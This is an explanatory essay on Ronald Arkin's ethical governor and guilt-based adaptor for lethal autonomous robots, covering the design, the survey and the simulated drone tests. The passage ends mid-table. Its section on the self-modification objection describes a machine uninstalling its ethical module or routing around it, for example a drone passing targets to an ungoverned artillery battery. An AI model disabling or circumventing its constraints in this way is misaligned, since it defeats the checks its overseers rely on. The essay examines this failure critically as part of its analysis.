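# Arkin's ethical governor for lethal robots and the self-modification objection

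## Arkin's project and the objection to fixed ethical modules

The ethical governor is a software component for armed robots that checks each shot the robot proposes before the weapon can fire, and blocks any that the laws of war would forbid. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it between 2006 and 2009 with a grant from the US Army, and his laboratory built a prototype that ran in simulation. He added an ethical adaptor, which switches off the robot's weapons step by step after unexpected harm, and a responsibility advisor, which makes operators read and accept the robot's constraints. Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI have argued against this kind of design in general, because they think a fixed ethical module will stop constraining a machine once the machine can rewrite itself.

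### The grant

Arkin came to the subject from ordinary robotics. He directed Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory and had written a textbook on behavior-based robots, machines that run on many simple reactions to their sensors. In 2006 he proposed a three-part project to the Army Research Office, which funds university science, and received $300,000 over three years. He told Communications of the ACM that the idea was "a hard sell". He had raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting and was surprised that nobody laughed. The grant was also far smaller than any he had received from the Defense Department before, which he thought might reflect the department's enthusiasm.

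The project spent about a year on an opinion survey, another on the design, and a third on a prototype and tests. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) called the engineering part an artificial "conscience", meaning limits on the robot's actions that come from the laws of war, a mission's orders and other requirements. He listed a staff of three half-time graduate students, one undergraduate and himself at a tenth of his working hours. They built the prototype in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions, and tried the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone, so the project's evidence about the governor's performance comes from simulation.

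Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use any of it. He said that researchers hear little back after handing in such a project. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposed a way to score a weapon's legal and ethical readiness before deployment. Two of the four authors work for the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work.

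### What Arkin claimed

In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, a paper from the project's first year, Arkin and Moshkina set out to study the thesis that robots could ultimately be more humane than human beings in war. They called such machines "humane-oids". Arkin later wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that he did not expect an autonomous system to be perfectly ethical in battle, but was convinced that it could behave more ethically than human soldiers can. He had called this his "research hypothesis" in a November 2008 remark to *The New York Times*, which the publisher of his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, reprints.

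Arkin cited a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq to show how badly human soldiers can behave. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, for instance by kicking them or needlessly wrecking their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of the whole group would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants.

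Arkin gave six reasons why a robot might do better than a human soldier, some stronger than others. Two need no new invention. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire when a target's identity is in doubt, and it does not get frightened or angry. Arkin also thought a robot could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of making new information fit existing beliefs, though whether it does depends on its software. This habit may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Two other reasons were forecasts that robots would have better sensors than human eyes and ears and would merge data from many sources faster. Finally, a robot in a mixed team could report crimes by its human comrades, and its presence might deter some of them.

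The figures on soldiers show that troops often fall short of the law, but they cannot show that a robot would come closer to it. Arkin openly described the work as very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether it would succeed. One of the "daunting problems" he said remained was that no perception software could tell combatants from noncombatants better than people do.

### Terms from the battlefield

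The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition is in a directive that the department updated in January 2023, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023) reported. A weapon that meets this definition counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) distinguishes the two types by who judges the target.

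Arkin drew nearly the same distinction in 2007, between a robot that acts as an extension of a soldier, who makes every decision to kill, and an autonomous robot, which needs people only to set its mission. The governor is for the autonomous kind. US planners now treat such weapons as a real possibility. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon acknowledges that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). In the same story, a Pentagon official insisted that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

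The laws of war are set out mainly in the Geneva Conventions and their later protocols, and bind every side in every war. Rules of engagement are orders for a particular force or mission that state when troops may or must use force. Military lawyers help write these rules, which must stay within the laws of war.

Military necessity is the requirement that an attack bring some military advantage. Arkin's prototype scores it from 1 to 5 by how much destroying a target matters to the mission. Proportionality, as Arkin and colleagues phrase it, rules out more force than the military objective needs. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions instead prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. Neither harm nor advantage has a unit of measurement, which is one reason people doubt that a machine can compare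 them. Discrimination, also called distinction, means telling fighters apart from civilians and from soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

A test case that Arkin and colleagues describe shows how the rules of engagement, discrimination, necessity and proportionality fit together. A drone has orders to attack enemy convoys inside zones its commanders have marked out, and it finds one there. A hospital stands to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The zones are part of the rules of engagement. Discrimination concerns whether the vehicles are an enemy convoy, and necessity concerns what destroying them would gain. Proportionality weighs that gain against the likely harm to the people in the hospital, the apartments and the taxi.

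### A planner above, behaviors below

Arkin put the governor into a type of robot called hybrid deliberative/reactive. The deliberative layer is a planner that holds the map and the mission and works out a route or a sequence of steps. It can run slowly. Below it, a reactive layer of behaviors ties sensor readings directly to responses, such as steering away from an obstacle, keeping to the flight path, or attacking a target of an approved kind. These behaviors run repeatedly at high speed, and the behavioral controller merges their outputs into a single command for the motors or the weapons. Engineers use both layers because a planner that had to recompute everything at each gust of wind would be too slow to fly the robot, and reactive behaviors alone could not carry out a mission.

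The governor then takes the finished command from the behavioral controller and allows, alters or stops it. If it refuses a command, it reports the refusal to the planner, which can look for another way to proceed. Arkin also proposed ethical behavioral control, which would build the constraints into the behaviors themselves, but the governor is the part his team built, and it most resembles the "module" in the objection.

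### The opinion survey

The first year's work was a web survey on lethal robots, open until October 2007. As far as Moshkina and Arkin knew, it was the first formal survey of its kind, and it offers some evidence on whether people wanted a machine like Arkin's. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, they compared three cases: a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. The more control moved away from the human, the less the respondents liked it. On average, 68% accepted the taking of human life by a soldier and 33% accepted it by an autonomous robot. Arkin reported in the project's final report that 56% disagreed or strongly disagreed that killing by an autonomous robot was acceptable.

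The wording of the question makes this result more awkward for Arkin. Moshkina and Arkin printed the question in a companion paper on the robotics researchers alone, which has the same main title. It asked about the taking of human life "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". Respondents were therefore to assume the compliance that the governor was supposed to deliver, and most of them still objected, so better obedience to the law would not have removed their objection.

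Another result was more favorable to the project: 59% of respondents agreed that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order from a human commander, 25% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or had no opinion. Support was lowest among those with policymaking experience, at 49%. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that the respondents cared more about a robot's ethical conduct than about human control over it. This goes too far, because the question did not separate the two. Someone can want a robot that will not fire on a school and also want a person who can switch it off. Of all respondents, 49% also thought that guilt would be a useful emotion in a military robot, and Arkin later tried to imitate guilt in the ethical adaptor.

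These percentages can't be generalized much beyond the people who answered. The survey team recruited through robotics newsletters and conferences, online discussion groups, and articles in magazines such as *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. Of the 430 people who gave usable responses, 234 (54%) had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of the three. Only 11% were women. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots.

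Moshkina and Arkin admitted that their sample was self-selected and did not represent the wider population, and they ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, the group they thought they had reached best. Of the 87 people who left the survey incomplete, 43% stopped at the questions about where soldiers and robots might acceptably serve, which Moshkina and Arkin attributed to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, the survey lost some of the people most opposed to lethal robots, and the true share of objectors may be higher than 56%.

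### The objection

The self-modification objection is that a sufficiently capable machine will eventually remove its ethical module or make it ineffective, because the module interferes with the machine's other goals and the machine can change its own software. The machine is like a student who installs a program on her laptop to block social media until six in the evening. The program works as intended, but she has the administrator's password, and at four o'clock, when her essay is going badly, she uninstalls it. Better rules would not solve this problem, just as a longer list of blocked sites would not have stopped the student.

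Routing around the module is a separate failure from removing it. The student leaves the blocker running and picks up her phone, which the program doesn't check. An armed drone might do something similar if its planner searched widely enough for ways to destroy a convoy. With its own missile blocked, it could pass the convoy's position to an artillery battery that has no governor. Nobody has tampered with the governor, and it has made no mistake about the actions it checked. Locking the module's code so that the machine cannot edit it prevents removal but does not stop the machine from routing around the module, which only a wider check or a narrower search can address.

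It is not obvious that an argument about powerful machines that change themselves applies to a rule checker on a drone. Arkin's robot seems unlikely to suffer either failure, because people wrote its rules, and the only ethical part of the prototype that changes in service is the adaptor, which can only take weapons away during a mission. Still, the comparison has some basis. Arkin presented the mathematics of his design in March 2008 at the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a meeting about machines of much wider ability than a drone. He also listed techniques for adapting the constraints after a violation among his unsolved problems, and his planner does look for another way when the governor refuses a shot.

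## How the ethical governor decides whether a robot may fire

Every command to fire that leaves the behavioral controller in Arkin's robot has to pass through the governor before it reaches the weapon. The governor is named after the one on James Watt's steam engine, a device that kept the engine running within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe theirs as largely a "bolt-on component" between the robot's architecture and its actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons.

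The ethical governor needs little interaction with the planner, and engineers could fit it to a robot that has no planner. If they removed the governor, the robot would still fly its route and attack whatever its behaviors selected.

### What the governor must guarantee

Arkin describes what a robot does at any moment with one equation, which Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides for a Tufts University course, lays out in compact form:

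ρ = C(G × B(S))

S is the robot's current sensor data. B is the robot's set of behaviors, each of which turns sensor data into a response, and G is a set of weights that determine how much each behavior counts. C combines the weighted responses into a single command, ρ (rho), which the behavioral controller outputs. On a drone, ρ might combine following the flight path with attacking a convoy below.

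Some of the possible commands are lethal. Arkin counts a lethal command as ethical if it satisfies every constraint in a set drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and as unethical otherwise. If U is the set of unethical lethal commands, the formal requirement is short:

for every command ρ that the robot carries out, ρ ∉ U

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of". The governor passes a lethal command outside U to the weapon. It replaces a command inside U with either the null response, written ø, which means no lethal action, or another command that the constraints permit, such as the same attack from a different release point. It also reports to the planner and warns the operator which constraint was at stake.

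This requirement is weaker than it may seem. Arkin defines the ethical set over the situations that the robot can discern, so a bomb that kills a family in a cellar the sensors missed need not violate it. A robot that never fires also satisfies it. And it covers only lethal commands, so a drone could get around it by radioing a convoy's position to an artillery battery.

### What a rule looks like inside the machine

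The prototype stores each constraint as a record with seven fields. The type marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. The logical form states, in a notation the software can evaluate, the conditions under which the constraint applies. An activity flag switches the constraint on or off for the current mission. A classification field groups constraints under headings such as discrimination or proportionality, but only to set the order in which the software processes them. The other three fields give the constraint's origin, a short description and the full text, so that an operator can see why the governor blocked a shot.

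One record from the prototype is a prohibition with the short description "Cultural Proximity Prohibition". Its origin is the laws of war, and its full text prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical form is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both parts are true, the prohibition applies and the robot may not fire. The logical form is stricter than the text it translates. The text forbids attacking a church, while the logical form forbids attacking an identified target near a church, even with a weapon that would leave the church untouched. Making a rule too strict is safer than making it too loose, but nothing in the governor compares the logical form with the text, so it would also apply a looser translation without detecting the error.

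The records are stored in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and the standing rules of engagement that apply to every mission. Any change to long-term memory needs special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Long-term memory is designed to hold only prohibitions, but short-term memory can also hold obligations.

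So only a mission's orders, never the law, can give the robot a reason to fire, and with no orders loaded it could not fire at all. Adding a prohibition can only shrink the set of shots the governor will pass, while adding an obligation can only enlarge it, within what the prohibitions allow. To make the robot more permissive, someone would have to add obligations, switch off prohibitions, or change the numbers used in the later tests.

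### From sensor readings to true and false statements

Before a logical form can be applied, the evidence generator must determine whether conditions such as "target within proximity of cultural landmark" are true. It uses the proposed command, sensor data on the target and its surroundings, and mission data such as the boundaries of the zones where the robot may attack. Arkin's design also uses the Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's network for sharing intelligence, to revise the robot's confidence about a target. His team had not yet chosen a method for this but thought it would probably involve probabilities.

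The generator turns all this into plain statements, for example that the target is inside a permitted zone or close to a medical facility, and posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that one process writes to and another reads. The governor rebuilds the evidence and reruns its tests every time a new command arrives. For example, it blocks a drone's proposal to attack a convoy beside a shrine, but the same proposal can pass once the convoy has driven clear.

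After a refusal, the planner looks for another way to attack. Any new attack with the robot's own weapons requires a new command, which must pass the same tests. Waiting for the convoy to leave the shrine would be a legally desirable alternative.

Next, a component called the constraint marshaller fetches all active constraints from both memories and delivers them to the constraint interpreter. The interpreter matches the statements on the blackboard to the terms in each constraint's logical form to determine which constraints apply. The prototype's interpreter was a logic program written in Lisp, a programming language long popular in AI research, and Arkin's team thought others could replace it with a more sophisticated one.

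Arkin and colleagues argue that ordinary predicate logic is enough because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they forbid or require. They think deontic logic, the formal logic of duties and permissions, would suit fields such as healthcare better. Their argument is plausible for a rule such as "do not attack outside the mission boundary". It is less plausible for rules with vague terms. Simple logic cannot handle vagueness, so those terms have to be made precise elsewhere, which for the cultural rule means in the evidence generator. Somebody has to decide how many feet count as "proximity" before the interpreter applies the rule, and the interpreter will treat the result as a fact.

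### The order of the tests

Before the governor evaluates a target, the robot must have authorization to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and someone must have assumed responsibility. The algorithm runs only while all three conditions hold.

The first test is whether the robot has identified its target with enough certainty. The perception system assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ (lambda). Each class has a threshold, τ (tau), set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a drone that identified an enemy truck with 85% certainty could not fire. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it could then maneuver to get a better look instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". The test is only as reliable as λ, and critics doubt that any machine can calculate a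 trustworthy λ in battle.

The interpreter then evaluates the active prohibitions, and a single true one blocks the shot. If the target is an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot changes that person's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If any other prohibition is true, the robot holds fire, reports, asks for a new plan and continues the mission.

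If no prohibition applies, the interpreter turns to the obligations. One true obligation is enough, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If none is true, the robot does not fire and carries on. Up to this point the logic comes to this:

fire only if λ ≥ τ, no active prohibition is true, and at least one active obligation is true

In Arkin's ethical governor, an obligation is a second condition that must be met before the robot may fire, rather than a command to shoot, as the word might suggest. The governor only examines commands that the behavioral controller has already proposed, so if the controller proposes nothing, the governor does nothing, however many obligations are true. This design is stricter than a rule that allows whatever the law does not forbid, because a robot under that rule could attack any lawful target it met, while Arkin's may attack only those that its orders single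 out.

When the tests fail, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the behavioral controller and the robot's actuators. The permitter removes the lethal part of the command. In the prototype, the drone resumed its mission, and the governor passed the name of the constraint responsible to the planner.

### The search for the least harm

A shot that passes these tests is lawful in principle, but the robot still has to choose how to carry it out. Arkin's team based this step on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The medieval principle of double effect excuses the deaths of innocent people in an attack if the attacker did not intend them and they are not out of proportion to the goal. Walzer thought this too lenient, because soldiers could foresee the deaths and simply accept them, so he added a duty to try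 to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible. Arkin and colleagues claim that a robot built on Walzer's principle would consider more options before firing than a typical soldier does.

The part of the governor that does this is the collateral damage estimator. It has a table of figures for each weapon: how likely the weapon is to destroy a given kind of target, and how far from the impact it harms fighters, civilians and buildings. Here are the figures for an attack on a small convoy of two to four vehicles:

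| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Harm to fighters within | Harm to civilians within | Damage to buildings within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500-pound guided bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin's team made these numbers up for the demonstration, and they don't represent the performance of real weapons. In every row, the team set the civilian radius at exactly double the radius for fighters, although a blast affects both alike. This overcounts civilian harm relative to enemy casualties, which makes the estimator more cautious.

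The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The estimator goes through every release point from which that weapon would do so and discards any point that would violate a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining point it estimates the "carnage", a total that takes in damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the point with the lowest total. Then it checks that total against the military necessity of the target, using this table:

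| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is acceptable, the governor approves that weapon and release point. If the harm is too high, or if no lawful release point exists, the estimator repeats the search with the next weapon. If no weapon qualifies, the search fails and the permitter suppresses the shot. In the first published version, the algorithm went directly from the search to the order to engage, and only the accompanying text described this refusal. Arkin and colleagues later added it to the algorithm as an explicit test.

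The entries in the necessity table are as hypothetical as the weapon figures. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, so the scale has only four distinct settings. At level 5 the table sets no limit on civilian harm, leaving the prohibitions and the preference for the least harmful release point to protect civilians. The protocol to the Geneva Conventions, however, prohibits excessive civilian harm no matter how valuable the target is. Capping the last row could make the table comply, but somebody would still have to choose the cap. The military necessity rating also comes from outside the governor, so two people who rate the same convoy differently can get different amounts of permitted harm from the same software.

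The search also falls short of Walzer's principle, because the estimator stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result and starts with the most effective one, which in the example is also by far the most destructive. If the bomb passes, the estimator never calculates whether a missile would have spared more people. The algorithm therefore finds the least harmful release point for the strongest weapon that the table allows, which can be much more harmful than the least harmful attack. Arkin's team described the aim as maximizing the chance of destroying the target while minimizing collateral damage, but these aims conflict, and the search order favors destroying the target. A designer could easily reverse the order, and the robot would then hurt fewer people but miss more targets.

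### The test mission

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone that flew a set path with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. A mission rule barred it from attacking outside two marked zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. The constraints in force also included two prohibitions from the laws of war, which protect cultural property and civilian hospitals. The mission area held no known high-value targets, so the team set military necessity at 2, which permits low collateral damage at most.

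The simulation assumed that the drone could reliably identify what it saw, so the target's identity as an enemy unit was entered on the blackboard as fact. Arkin and colleagues accepted that such recognition was beyond the technology of the time in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. They also programmed the behavioral controller to propose an attack on every enemy unit the drone identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

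A controller that always tries to fire is a fair test of the governor's veto in that no real controller could try to fire more often. But the test was also easy, because the controller proposed the same simple attack each time and left the governor to find a better release point. It never searched for a target or angle that the rules missed, as a planner with many options and a strong incentive to complete its mission might.

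### Enemy soldiers at a funeral

In the test that Arkin's team based loosely on a real event, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery. The controller proposes to attack, and the command goes to the governor. The evidence generator posts four relevant statements: the target is in a permitted zone, the drone has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark.

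The marshaller fetches the active constraints, and the interpreter checks the prohibitions first. The cultural rule applies when an identified target is near a landmark. The team had classed the cemetery as a landmark, and both conditions are met. The interpreter sends the suppression message, the permitter stops the attack, and the governor reports the cultural rule to the planner as the reason. One true prohibition is enough to stop an attack, so the governor does not evaluate the obligations or the damage estimate.

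The governor stopped the attack, as its designers wanted, because the soldiers were in a cemetery. None of the rules the team listed for the test mentions mourners, so the funeral itself played no part. If the same soldiers had gathered around a grave in an open field inside the zone, those rules would not have stopped the attack, and only the damage estimate would have protected any relatives beside them. A human officer might hold fire because it is a funeral, but the governor can do so only if someone has anticipated funerals and written a rule for them.

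### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the second test, the enemy convoy is between the hospital, the apartment building and the parked taxi. The controller again proposes to attack, and this time the interpreter finds no prohibition that applies. The governor forbids attacking an enemy near the cemetery with any weapon, but it allows an attack near the hospital if the building stays outside the blast, which it checks at a later step.

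The interpreter then finds a true obligation, the mission's order to engage enemy convoys, and the estimator begins its search with the GBU-12. The governor discards one candidate release point as a violation of the laws of war because it would put the hospital inside the circle of structural damage. No prohibition covers the apartment building, but damaging a heavily populated building would exceed the low level of harm that a necessity of 2 permits. The search continues until it finds a point that leaves both buildings undamaged. No point removes all risk to civilians, and a strike from the approved point may kill whoever is in the taxi.

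Moving the release point helps because of the invented radii. The bomb harms fighters up to 1,000 feet away but damages buildings only within 500 feet, so it can land well to one side of the convoy and still count as destroying it. With a smaller lethal radius, the governor would have had fewer release points to choose from and might have found none acceptable. The civilian radius is 2,000 feet, yet the taxi's occupants were the only likely deaths in the result. Either the buildings stood farther away than that, or the estimator treated people inside an undamaged building as safe.

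Some of these protections depend on the necessity number. At 1, the table permits no collateral damage, so the bomb would fail the check and the estimator would move on to the Hellfire, whose civilian radius is 20 feet. If the missile had a suitable release point, the taxi would probably survive. At 5, the table would no longer protect the apartment building. The estimator would still choose a release point that spares the building if one existed, but otherwise the governor would let the bomb damage it. The hospital is protected at every necessity level because a prohibition covers it, and necessity cannot outweigh a prohibition.

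The order of the search also matters in the taxi case. The drone was carrying four Hellfires, but the algorithm did not need to consider them once the bomb passed. If each missile has a 20% chance of destroying the convoy and the shots are independent, all four fail with a probability of 0.8 to the fourth power, about 41%. Firing them all would therefore succeed about 59% of the time, against 90% for a single bomb. Whether the extra 31 percentage points are worth the risk to a taxi driver is debatable, but Walzer's duty to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible seems to require at least comparing the two options, which the governor does not do.

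Both tests show that the software carried out the algorithm, but they give little evidence of how often the governor would err in situations its designers had not foreseen. They are worked examples with known answers, and the same team wrote the rules, the weapon figures and the situations.

### Building the limits into the behaviors

The governor acts only after the robot has settled on an attack. Arkin's other proposal, ethical behavioral control, designs the robot's behaviors so that they do not produce unlawful attacks in the first place. Briggs sums up this alternative as "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!" in slides that continue the comparison with a steam engine.

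The formal requirement is similar to the governor's, but it applies to each behavior's response before merging rather than to the merged command, ρ. For every stimulus a behavior receives, its response must lie outside the set of unethical lethal responses. In the cemetery test, a behavior for attacking enemy soldiers would take the cemetery into account itself and produce no attack, so the governor would have nothing to block.

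A robot benefits from having both the governor and limits inside its behaviors. Suppose one behavior picks a lawful release point for a bomb while another steers the drone away from ground fire. Each is acceptable alone, but the merged command could release the bomb a few hundred feet off, over the hospital. Only a check on the combined command would catch that. However, if the robot relies on the governor alone, one wrong statement on the blackboard can be enough to allow an unlawful shot. Limits inside the behaviors would give some protection if the governor failed, provided they did not depend on the same faulty evidence. They would also be harder to remove, because no single part would contain them all.

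In his final report to the Army, Arkin listed the governor and ethical behavioral control as separate recommendations, and his team expected that a deployed robot would probably have limits in its behavioral controller as well as a governor. Ethical behavioral control was much less developed than the governor. Briggs quotes Arkin describing his ideas for it as "initial thoughts" that would need more research before anyone could formalize them for general use. Arkin's list of "daunting problems" also included the lack of a way to ensure that intelligent behaviors respond only within strict ethical bounds. The always-firing controller in the 2009 simulations had no such limits, so those tests don't show whether ethical behavioral control would work.

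## How the constraints can change: the adaptor, the responsibility advisor and overrides

The governor applies the constraints and numbers it holds when the robot proposes a shot, so changing them changes what the robot may do. In Arkin's design, people make most of the changes. Before a mission, they write the constraints in both memories and choose the numbers that the governor's tests use. During the mission, an operator can stop a shot that the governor has approved or, with a second person's agreement, allow one that it has blocked.

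The robot's own software can change much less. It reclassifies a surrendering enemy as a noncombatant, and the ethical adaptor makes weapons unavailable after unexpected harm. Arkin's team also planned a review after each mission that could produce new prohibitions. New evidence, such as a convoy's departure from a shrine, can change the governor's decision without changing any rule.

### When guilt rises

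The adaptor keeps a running number that Arkin's team called guilt. Arkin and colleagues point out that the word refers only to a variable that alters the robot's behavior, not to a feeling. They took the term from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which also includes shame, compassion and gratitude. People who feel ashamed think they are bad, while people who feel guilty think they did something bad, and psychologists have linked guilt to efforts to do better. The adaptor copies only this last effect, by making the robot's later strikes less destructive after one goes wrong.

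Guilt can rise because operators or other friendly troops criticize what the robot did. It can also rise because of the robot's own check, which starts automatically after every weapon release. The robot estimates the damage from its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence it can get. It counts noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings, and compares each with the figure that the governor's collateral damage estimator predicted before the shot. For each type of damage, guilt rises if

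observed damage − predicted damage > t

where t is a tolerance that the designers choose. If they set t to zero for noncombatant casualties, one more casualty than predicted is enough.

This check responds to failed predictions rather than to harm itself. Suppose the estimator predicts that two civilians will die, the governor approves the strike, and two civilians die. The difference between predicted and actual deaths is zero, so guilt doesn't rise. Arkin's team wanted guilt to follow only from unintended effects, and the governor had already accepted those two deaths as proportionate. But this means the adaptor doesn't limit the total number of civilians a robot may kill in a mission, as long as the estimator predicts the deaths correctly.

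The check also depends on someone finding the dead. Bodies under a collapsed roof are hard to see from the air, and if no friendly troops are nearby, the robot may not record the deaths. In the example Arkin's team published, ground forces found the casualties.

### The formula

To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin's team adapted a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. The original gives the probability P that a particular person feels guilty in a particular situation:

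logit(P) = a(β − θ)

β (beta) is the situation's power to cause guilt, θ (theta) is the person's threshold for feeling it, and a is a weight for the situation. The logit, ln(P / (1 − P)), stretches a probability between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. If β equals θ, the person has an even chance of feeling guilty.

Arkin's team dropped the probability and used the right-hand side as an amount:

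Guilt = a(β − θ)

The adaptor adds this amount to the running total after each incident. β is a weighted sum of four counts, plus a term, τ, that comes from operator input. (This τ is unrelated to the governor's certainty threshold, which uses the same letter.) The designers set the weights at infinity for friendly casualties, 1 for noncombatant casualties, 50 for noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows, and 25 for excessive damage to civilian buildings. Arkin and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary placeholders that should not guide any real mission.

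These values are a little strange even as placeholders. One friendly casualty disarms the robot completely, while a civilian death that the estimator foresaw counts for almost nothing, though the component is meant to support laws that exist largely to protect civilians. A possible defense is that killing one's own side is always a mistake, while the law tolerates some civilian deaths.

Somebody sets the threshold θ for each robot at the start of a mission. The psychologists' formula gives a probability, so a person below the threshold still has some chance of feeling guilty. The adaptor's formula gives an amount of guilt, which is negative when β is smaller than θ. The software must treat negative guilt as zero, because Arkin's team specified that the total can only rise. Since the adaptor subtracts θ from the β of every incident, a high θ would let the robot keep its weapons after mistakes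 that would otherwise make it lose some of them.

### Two strikes by an unmanned helicopter

Arkin's team demonstrated the adaptor in simulation with an unmanned helicopter that patrols between two zones and has orders to attack enemy fighters it identifies there. It carries GBU guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Weapons of similar destructive power share a class, but these three each have their own. More destructive classes have lower guilt thresholds, so the adaptor disables the bombs first. At the maximum guilt of 100, it disables every weapon. The mission has medium military necessity, for which the team set *a* to 0.75.

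In the first zone, the helicopter finds an enemy unit. The estimator predicts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings, and the helicopter drops a bomb. Ground forces then discover two dead noncombatants, and the robot's sensors show a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The adaptor calculates:

Guilt = 0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The 2 is the number of people killed. Each 1 is one step on a rough scale of harm, because the estimator predicted no casualties or damage to buildings and the actual level of each was low. Most of the total therefore comes from the estimator being wrong by one step on each count. The published sum also multiplies zero friendly casualties by infinity, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so the software has to handle that case separately. The sum omits θ and τ, which amounts to setting both to zero.

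The calculation does not quite match the description of the weights. The 50 and the 25 are supposed to apply to harm beyond what military necessity allows. If medium necessity corresponds to level 3 in the governor's table, it allows medium collateral damage. This strike caused only low damage, so it would not have exceeded that allowance. Arkin and colleagues connect the calculation to the description by noting that the prediction and the choice of weapon already depend on necessity. But a program that followed the description literally would have added only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and the helicopter would probably have kept its bombs.

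The total of 57.75 is above the threshold for the bombs' class, so the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. Because the Hellfires still work, their threshold must be 57.75 or higher.

In the second zone, the helicopter attacks another target with a Hellfire and again causes more noncombatant casualties than the estimator predicted. This time the total reaches 100 and every weapon switches off. The second strike must have added at least 42.25. If the estimate was again one step too low on casualties and the strike damaged no buildings, six casualties would have brought the total to 99.75 and seven to 100.5. Nothing in the design suggests that the seventh person should matter more than the sixth, but any fixed limit creates a case like this.

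The formal rule for the limit is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø

V_guilt is the current total, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions the robot may take. Once the total passes the maximum, that set is empty, regardless of the robot's orders. The robot can still carry out reconnaissance in the field. It gets its weapons back only after a review at the end of the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor first.

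The adaptor reduces the blast of the next mistake but does not correct the cause of the first. The bomb killed two people because the estimator, or the sensor data it used, was wrong, and the Hellfire strike relied on the same estimator with the same faults. On the team's invented weapon figures, the reduction in blast is large, but a missile is also much less likely than the bomb to destroy the target, and a robot that keeps trying may fire several.

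Arkin and colleagues admit that the adaptor has many parameters, about as many as other control systems. They argue that uncertain or inaccurate results can only make the robot less destructive, and that a robot able to "throw down one's arms" is better than one without such a mechanism. This seems right as a reason to have an adaptor, but it is a weaker defense of the particular parameter values, because a badly set adaptor may do almost nothing while commanders rely on it.

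### The same deaths on a more important mission

Arkin's team set a at 1 for missions of low military necessity and 0.5 for those of high necessity. Their reason is that a high-priority mission can accept significant collateral damage without much guilt. If the counts from the first strike stay the same and only the mission's importance changes, the results are:

| Military necessity | a | Guilt from one strike | Identical strikes needed to pass 100 |
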